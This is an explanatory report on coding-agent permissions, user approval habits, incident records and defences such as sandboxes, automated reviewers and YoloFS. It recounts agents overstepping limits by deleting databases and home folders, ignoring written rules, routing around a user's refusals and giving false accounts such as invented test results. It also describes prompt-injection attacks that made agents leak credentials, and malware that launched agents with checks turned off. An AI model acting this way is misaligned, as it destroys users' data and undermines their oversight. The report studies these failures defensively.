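People give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

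Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

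The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Users who are asked to approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but users who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt it, so some of the added interruptions may simply replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more help from a person. Heavy users may also have differed from the start, since reaching 750 sessions in the five months before the study came out required an average of about five a day.

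When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons. Most interruptions therefore don't seem to be about safety, although some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

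Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the action takes long enough to stop. A deletion can finish before anyone has read the command. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from the analytics company's customers, suggests that people do little during the longest turns. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the turn, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Part of this gap comes from measuring activity as a share of the turn, because five minutes is half of a ten-minute turn but only a twelfth of an hour-long one. The data also can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding information.

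### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found little sign that programmers who check an agent's code carefully also check its commands. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for using the internet or other outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

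Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. The survey is compatible with careful code reviewers having anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher odds of often approving at least one type of action this way.

Wu and colleagues suggest that actions are harder to review than code. Programmers can read a *diff*, a list of changed lines, after the agent has finished and return to it later. To review a command, they have to predict its effect, which may never show up in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

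Of the 147 developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who didn't. The difference remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because the better-informed developers may have been watching the agent's output instead of studying its requests, or may have differed in some other way that the survey didn't measure.

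Wu and colleagues found no significant link between the autonomy developers gave agents and the safeguards they reported, such as restrictions on what the agent could access. They made 110 comparisons, each between autonomy in one kind of work and one safeguard. These results don't support the idea that people gave agents more freedom only behind stronger protection. In 48 of 77 other comparisons, greater autonomy was associated with less careful approval.

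Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so their survey can't show how many actions ran without a prompt. Approving a familiar command quickly may be sensible, and they don't treat it as a mistake. They had to decide which of their 583 submissions to trust, because many were duplicates, incomplete or suspiciously fast. But the main results were in the same direction for people recruited through social media and people recruited through a paid research service.

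### What makes people say yes

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide on agent permissions. They interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work, then used the findings to design a survey that 115 others completed. Of those, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Request or circumstance | Effect on the answer | Share of 107 respondents |
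|---|---|---|
| Reading without changing anything | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| An isolated or controlled environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Root access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

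Most respondents described sensible distinctions between requests, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. Similarly, more Android users said they had rejected an app over its permissions than could describe doing so.

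People may also grant permissions that conflict with their own rules without noticing. Someone who would never let an agent read a file of passwords might still let it run any Python command, and Python can open that file. The conflict is easy to miss because the permission mentions Python but not the files it can read.

In the interviews, people gave reasons for their behavior that usage logs don't record. One person sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions because having to click something every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." Three said they paid less attention when a controlled environment limited what the agent could reach.

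One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Finding another way is useful if the user objected to one command, but not if they objected to the whole approach.

### Carelessness, or a reasonable bargain

People who bypass permissions may just be careless, and some experimental evidence supports this. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

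The same people also reject plans and correct an agent that misunderstands them, which carelessness doesn't explain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to pay most attention to whether they will get what they asked for. Agents also misunderstand tasks more often than they try something destructive, so people have more occasions to correct misunderstandings.

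Bypassing permission prompts can also be reasonable when the requests are nearly always harmless. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex use, the automated reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions that needed approval. Suppose all 7 denials were right and a person had answered the 720 requests instead. At five seconds each, that would have taken an hour. If the person caught dangerous commands at the same overall rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, they would have stopped about one of the seven.

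Whether stopping that one action is worth an hour depends on what the action would have done. Overwriting a scratch file does little harm, but deleting a company's database could do harm that far outweighs the time saved, often to someone other than the person clicking. The calculation also omits the fact that Full Access removes the sandbox.

Months of harmless requests can mislead people about the remaining risk. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant confirmations don't produce safe behaviour, but distinguishes accidental damage from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A user's past sessions give some idea of how often the agent makes mistakes with their files, but they are a much weaker guide to the risk of an attack, which may arrive with the next web page or package the agent opens.

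Safer alternatives also take time to set up, while a programmer who finds the prompts intolerable and the sandbox awkward to configure can get rid of both problems with one setting.

### How many bypass sessions run in a container

Some bypass sessions involve little risk to the user's own files. A programmer might start a container with a copy of the project and no passwords, let the agent work without permission prompts, and delete the container afterwards.

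Nobody has published the share of bypass sessions that run this way. If it were 90%, 2.5% of all interactive Claude Code sessions would start in bypass mode on an unprotected computer, and if it were 10%, 22.5% would. The surveys and company figures can't narrow this range because none of them record both a session's permission mode and the environment it runs in.

Indirect evidence suggests that isolation is only part of the explanation. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, so people who write them are loosening permissions in sessions that still have prompts. UpGuard found 8,341 permissions containing usernames in file paths such as `/Users/johndoe/`. macOS keeps home folders under `/Users`, while Linux, which containers usually run, keeps them elsewhere, so many of those permissions probably came from people's own computers. They show that people relax the checks outside containers,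 but not how often those people use bypass mode.

Anthropic could probably learn more by counting how many bypass sessions run in a recognised sandbox, using a check similar to the one Claude Code already makes before it lets someone with root rights use bypass mode. A newer count would also help because the 25% figure predates the August change of default. Since then, some people who used bypass mode only to avoid the prompts may have moved to auto mode. Others may have kept bypass mode because they want no reviewer of any kind, or because they work in a container and don't need one.

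## Reports of harm from agents with broad access

Agents have sometimes done harm on people's own computers, both in bypass sessions and in sessions with the usual checks switched on. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In one incident, Claude Code deleted files it was supposed to archive, removing years of material from a teacher's folder. In another, Codex deleted personal photos over two days, although the user's written instructions limited deletions to the project folder.

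### What the agents damaged

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and login keys, in 17%. These percentages exclude reports that lacked the relevant detail.

The harm reached outside the project in 42% of cases. It affected system files in 15%, the user's own files in 14% and secrets in 13%. A sandbox that confined agents to their projects could have prevented much of that harm. But the other 58% of cases happened inside the project, where sandboxes normally let coding agents write.

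In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not fully recover what they had lost. They recovered none of it in 23% of cases and only part of it in 17%. Users recovered their files with substantial effort, for example from backups, in another 29%, and easily in 31%.

Agents gave users little warning. In 68% of the reports that described an agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it generated a false account, such as invented test results. Most users (83%) still noticed the harm immediately, and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% never noticed, and their cases are known only because security researchers reported them. Most of these cases were silent leaks of login details, which are probably more common than in the study's count because victims can't report leaks they don't know about.

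### More than one cause per report

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and found that the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user to 105.

| Source | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | Deleted a folder when the user asked to rename it |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | Discarded three days of saved work despite a written rule against it |
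| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent passwords to an attacker |
| Harness | Failed guardrail | 147 | Blocked its own file-reading tool but allowed a shell command that read the same file |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | Let the agent overwrite a file of passwords because it was in the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | Ran Cursor in bypass mode, and the agent deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor |
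| User | Uninformative approval | 31 | Saw only the first of several linked commands in the prompt |

These numbers add up to far more than 290 because most losses require several failures. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The model chose the wrong files, the harness offered no way to allow only the deletions the user wanted, and the user removed the safeguard. Avoiding any one of these failures could have prevented the loss, so the counts aren't shares of the blame.

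The harness's high count also depends on how the researchers defined its failures. "Rigid policy" covers both rules that were too loose and rules so strict that people turned them off. Unlike the damage figures, the cause counts also include the 83 weaknesses. Many reports describe harness bugs, such as a prompt that keeps returning after the user has chosen "don't ask again". An AI agent first labeled most of the reports, and the researchers then checked the labels. The researchers used the results to argue for YoloFS, their own file system, so they had a reason to look for faults that a file system could fix.

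### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what happened next.

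The agent found that a login credential didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, which it had found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it also allowed storage volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with the backups.

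The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover any newer data.

Railway eventually recovered all the data, Abdelwahab wrote in the hosting company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data and gave every token full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab conceded that the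 process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than it needed.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This fits the events, but the model generated the explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the command. Crane doesn't mention Cursor's approval settings, so it is unclear from the account whether anyone saw an approval prompt. A token with narrower permissions would have helped, but a sandbox that only stopped the agent from changing local files would not, because the database was on Railway's computers.

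### Malware that started the agents itself

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, and programmers install it about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an account from the company behind Nx, reports that attackers published malicious versions on 26 August 2025, which stayed available for four hours. On each computer that installed them, the malware collected login tokens and other secrets and published them under the victim's own GitHub account. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's agent Q, it also started them with permission checks off and used them to search for more files to steal.

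*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a security company that investigated the attack, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. Within two days, attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to publish victims' private code. Wiz found that this exposed over 6,700 private repositories (project folders on GitHub) from at least 480 accounts. *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), by GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, puts the number of exposed private repositories at 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in the exposed code, of which 11,168 still worked.

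Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations about the leak, and the vast majority said they had not known about it. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the published copies. GitHub then cancelled most of those tokens itself.

The agents added little to the damage. In GitGuardian's data, they produced the file list that the malware requested on 95 of 366 computers (26%). Wiz estimates that they helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. It found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini CLI's searches failed because it is restricted to the project folder by default. Some Claude Code sessions failed because bypass mode required an approval first, and others because the user's account had run out of credit.

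Keeping permission prompts on did not protect users, because the malware started new agent sessions with its own settings. Critics of the Windows 7 beta had raised a similar objection when they found that a script could turn UAC off. The malware already had the user's rights, so the agent gave it a more flexible way to search but no additional access. Gemini's folder restriction worked because it still applied in bypass mode.

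### Reports without a rate

Calculating a rate of harm from these reports requires the number of sessions, which only the companies have. For example, 80 reports, or 28% of the total, involved automatic approval. If 10% of all sessions used automatic approval, those sessions produced reports about 3.4 times as often as the rest. If half did, they produced reports less than half as often. Anthropic's figure of 25% for bypass mode would make the two rates about equal, but it covers one product, dates from after the study's period and leaves out sessions with broad allow rules.

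People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than ten minutes of lost edits, which they will probably just restore. They seldom report harm that a confirmation prompt prevented. In one of the 290 reports, a user asked Copilot to move a file and it proposed deleting the whole folder. The user saw the prompt and stopped it, and most people would have moved on without reporting it. Most of the reports come from GitHub, so the collection also favours products whose users report bugs there.

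Leaked secrets are one kind of harm with a measurable rate, because anyone can count the changes to public code on GitHub that expose a secret and those that don't. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises GitGuardian's finding that in 2025, changes made with AI tools leaked secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers. The people who use these tools may have less experience or work on different kinds of projects, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. The figure also covers only secrets in published code, so it excludes other harms, such as an agent deleting a home folder.

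### What companies changed

Some companies changed their defaults soon after an incident. In July 2025, an agent from the app-building service Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

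Railway's change is the clearest example. Its website had always given customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the same 48-hour undo period to the API, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. Like the firewall that Microsoft turned on after the Windows worms, this protected customers without requiring them to do anything, whichever agent they used. Railway promised only to review how customers create tokens.

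Nx now requires a person to approve every release and no longer uses the kind of token that the attackers stole. An old default had also helped the attackers. In February 2023, GitHub stopped giving automated jobs in new repositories permission to change code, but it left existing repositories as they were. Nx's older repository still had the looser setting two and a half years later.

OpenAI had a different problem, because its agent already ran in a sandbox by default and the damage happened after users had turned the sandbox off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user in Australia describes losing files from the desktop and several projects on 7 March while Codex was in Full Access mode. Zhong and colleagues include a similar report of more than 370 gigabytes of lost files, and at least eight other people said it matched their own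 experience.

Codex deleted users' files again in July, this time with the new model GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, found that the deletions mostly happened in Full Access mode, with neither a sandbox nor the automated reviewer (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the home folder's location, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more safeguards in the harness and more effort to steer people to safer modes, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports. Full Access remained available. The March and July deletions may have had different causes, but both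 happened in a mode that left the model's mistakes unchecked.

Makers of other tools have begun to treat agents differently from people. When Prisma's database management software detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it refuses to proceed until a person consents. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* argues that this safeguard is not enough and that an agent should have no way to start such an action.

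In late 2025, Google's coding program Antigravity erased a developer's entire D: drive after being asked to clear a cache, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. The agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without waiting for approval. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's forum, another user reports that Antigravity wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026. Google may have added protections after the first incident that didn't cover the second.

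Some defaults became looser during the same period. In two reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, users complained about Codex. One objected that OpenAI had removed a read-only approval mode, so Codex applied edits without asking. The other found that Codex had started running Docker commands without confirmation, which in effect gave it root access to the computer.

### What users changed

There is much less evidence about users' habits. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user whose projects, photos and videos Antigravity had deleted describes using it again on a different computer, where it deleted a new project almost two months later. This is one person's account and may not be typical, but the survey by Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who knew of incidents approved actions more carefully.

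By mid-2026, the Replit, Nx and Antigravity cases had been widely reported, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions still started in bypass mode. Without a comparable figure from before July 2025, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the incidents reduced that share.

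## Tests of alternatives to asking the user

A company that wants to depend less on its users' answers can confine the agent, have a second model review its actions, or make the agent's changes reversible. Companies and researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate experiments with different tasks.

### Limits on files and on the network

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts commands' access to files and the network. Commands can change files only in the project folder. They can connect only to approved sites, through a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new ones.

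Neither network isolation nor file isolation works well alone. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them. Without network isolation, it could send the user's login keys to an attacker. Without file isolation, it could change a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, and reach the network that way.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or sessions behind this figure, and the figure measures interruptions, not harm.

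An exercise in February 2026 provides better evidence that confinement prevents harm. A researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that included sending cloud login details to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, either by keeping the login details out of its reach or by blocking the transfer.

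An agent restricted to a list of approved sites can still leak a user's files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now blocks any request from the agent to those servers that doesn't carry the session's own credentials.

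Tight limits also get in the way of ordinary work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox either blocked legitimate commands or left valuable files exposed. Some users turned off sandboxes that kept interrupting their work. Companies loosen their own designs for similar reasons. Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine but still runs the agent's code inside it.

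### Limits that users write themselves

Users might make better decisions about what an agent may do by writing rules in advance, in plain language, than by approving one command at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

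One group of participants approved or refused each action. In another group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The remaining participants wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model passed on doubtful actions | Wrote their own rules |
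|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rules group and the model group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

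The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked that kind of overreach without interfering with any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", although they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that the tasks wouldn't require private information.

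People with rules also approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Part of that gap may be because the most cautious people with rules had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That doesn't explain why people with rules blocked less overall, since the total includes automatic blocks. Yan could not identify the reason.

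The participants had no money or data at stake. Late in the study, Yan also added people to the rules group only, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. The four categories may have been too broad. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

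### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them. Based on Anthropic's published counts, both caught 137 commands, only the reviewer caught 800, only the tester caught 6, and neither caught 110. Adding the testers' judgement to the reviewer's would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943. The testers' rate fell from about 17% to 5% as they saw more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat.

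The testers were not working on their own projects, and people in the browser-warning experiment were more careful when they used their own bank passwords. So the 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often a programmer would stop the same command at work. But low stakes can't fully explain the low rate, because Yan's participants also had nothing to lose and still blocked 60% of overreach when asked to approve each action. They answered only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

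The experiment also made the reviewer's job fairly easy, because each planted command was clearly dangerous. Real overreach can look like a sensible next step. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while working for Anthropic staff. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

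The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It works in two stages. First, a fast filter decides whether to block each action, and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again, reasoning step by step. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted that the two stages together miss more overreaching actions because they cause far fewer interruptions.

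Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison would unfairly favor auto mode if the systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in that mode.

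Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the models were already resisting nearly every attack, leaving little for the reviewer to stop. The Codex results show more clearly how much a reviewer helps. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded under Full Access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%.

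In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 that left the sandbox. The agent found a safer method after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. A person would have been interrupted 3 times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show whether the 7 denied actions, or any of the other 713, were dangerous. In separate tests on artificial cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions. They warn that it does not guarantee security and cannot detect harm inside the sandbox.

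### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and the rest harmless. Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of overreaching actions in March, so it would stop about 8.3 of the 10. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would also block about 40 harmless requests. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Who answers | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,990 |
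|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 0 | 0 |
| A person who does as well as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | Not measured |
| A person as inattentive as testers after 50 prompts | 0.5 | Not measured |
| Claude Code's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 |
| Claude Code's full reviewer | 8.3 | 40 |
| Codex's reviewer | 9.0 | 90 |

About five in six of the full reviewer's blocks would be mistakes, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. A mistaken block usually does little harm, since the agent tries another way. A person who spent five seconds on each request would need almost 14 hours to answer them all.

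These rates come from different tests, so readers can't use the table to rank the products. Codex's 9.0 comes from artificial cases and Claude Code's 8.3 from 52 real ones. The figure of 90 harmless requests counts Codex's reviewer as wrong whenever it denied something a user had approved, which it did 0.9% of the time, but some of those approvals may have been careless. In practice, Codex's reviewer would receive only the requests that leave the sandbox. The fairest comparison is between people and Claude Code's reviewer on the testers' commands, where the figures would be 1.4 and 8.9.

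The table also counts every dangerous request equally. A request that Claude Code's reviewer misses might only overwrite a scratch file, or it might delete a company's database. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Changes that the user can undo

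A mistake matters less if the user can reverse it. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store. The agent sees the changed version, but the original stays as it was until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself.

Suppose an agent runs the photo-shrinking script `resize.py`, and the script also deletes the full-size originals. After the command, YoloFS shows the agent which files were deleted, and the agent can return to a snapshot from just before it ran. If the agent sees nothing wrong, the user can still reject the deletions in the final review. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can apply to that file no matter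 which command tries to open it.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command caused damage that its name did not suggest. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8. In one of these, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted two files, which the agent judged unusual and undid. In the other 3 tasks it accepted the damage as normal. For example, a script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for part of the job. YoloFS held those changes for the user to review. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other.

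Those 3 cases end well only if the user spots the damage, and no users took part in the test. A list of changed files is easier to judge than a command, and people reject plans far more often than commands. But a long session could produce a long list, which people might approve out of habit. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier for the agent to notice.

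Another 112 tasks each involved one ordinary operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, with its sandbox, completed all of them and also averaged 0.4 prompts, but unlike the sandbox, YoloFS also protects files inside the project, where 58% of the damage in the collected reports occurred. Real users would have more to do than these counts suggest, because a program answered the prompts and always chose "don't ask again" when it could, and the counts leave out the final review.

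YoloFS can't reverse anything that happens on another computer, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. Only the company that holds the data can make such a deletion reversible, as Railway later did.

Reversibility can also help an automated reviewer by letting it see what a command does before deciding. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network off and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. The reviewer then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell, for example, whether `make clean` will remove temporary files, as it does in one project, or delete the source code, as it might in another, because the effect depends on a file in each project that defines what "clean" means.

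The researchers extended the YoloFS tests to 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe one that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 8 of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 36 with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 of the 102 safe tasks. On a separate set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of the others. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode, but the test used an OpenAI model as its reviewer and a model from another company as the agent, so the result doesn't measure the product as sold. Each system attempted each task only once.

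### Whether review counts as least privilege

An automated reviewer decides which actions go ahead, but the agent keeps all of its user's rights. If the reviewer misses a dangerous command and there is no sandbox, nothing else limits the damage. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* to relying on AI-based protections, because their answers can vary, and wanted agents to run in a sandbox by default. After the experiment with testers, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant confirmation. But the reviewer had still missed 11% of the commands, and Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

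The objection is correct by Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, because least privilege concerns the rights a program holds, and a reviewer doesn't reduce them. But a reviewer can stop an agent from acquiring more rights. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the action.

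*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how close a reviewer comes to least privilege in practice. The test presents the reviewer with actions that a task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. Each action has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and the score is the weight of the allowed actions divided by the weight of all the actions presented. A reviewer that refuses ten needless reads but allows one needless payment has stopped ten of the eleven actions, yet its score is 27/37, so it leaves 73% of the unnecessary privilege open.

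Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including auto mode, and found that they left very different amounts of privilege open. Neither the number of attacks a system stopped nor the number of tasks the agent completed predicted that amount. It also changed when the researchers asked the same questions again, whereas a sandbox with fixed rules returns the same answer every time. This variation supports Willison's complaint about unpredictability.

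The main reply to Willison is that a limit protects only people who leave it on. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with the sandbox for people's use of Full Access. Suppose a sandbox stopped every dangerous action when enabled, while a reviewer missed 17% of them but was never turned off. If everyone did the same amount of work, the reviewer would stop more dangerous actions once more than 17% of users had disabled the sandbox. Nobody has published how many people disable a sandbox because it blocks their work, so this part of the dispute remains open.

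The reply also supports adding a reviewer to a sandbox more than it supports replacing the sandbox with a reviewer. The sandbox can let most actions run without approval, while the reviewer handles the exceptions that would otherwise annoy the user. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". However, Claude Code turns on auto mode by default but leaves the sandbox off.

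## Which operating-system lessons carry over to agent tools

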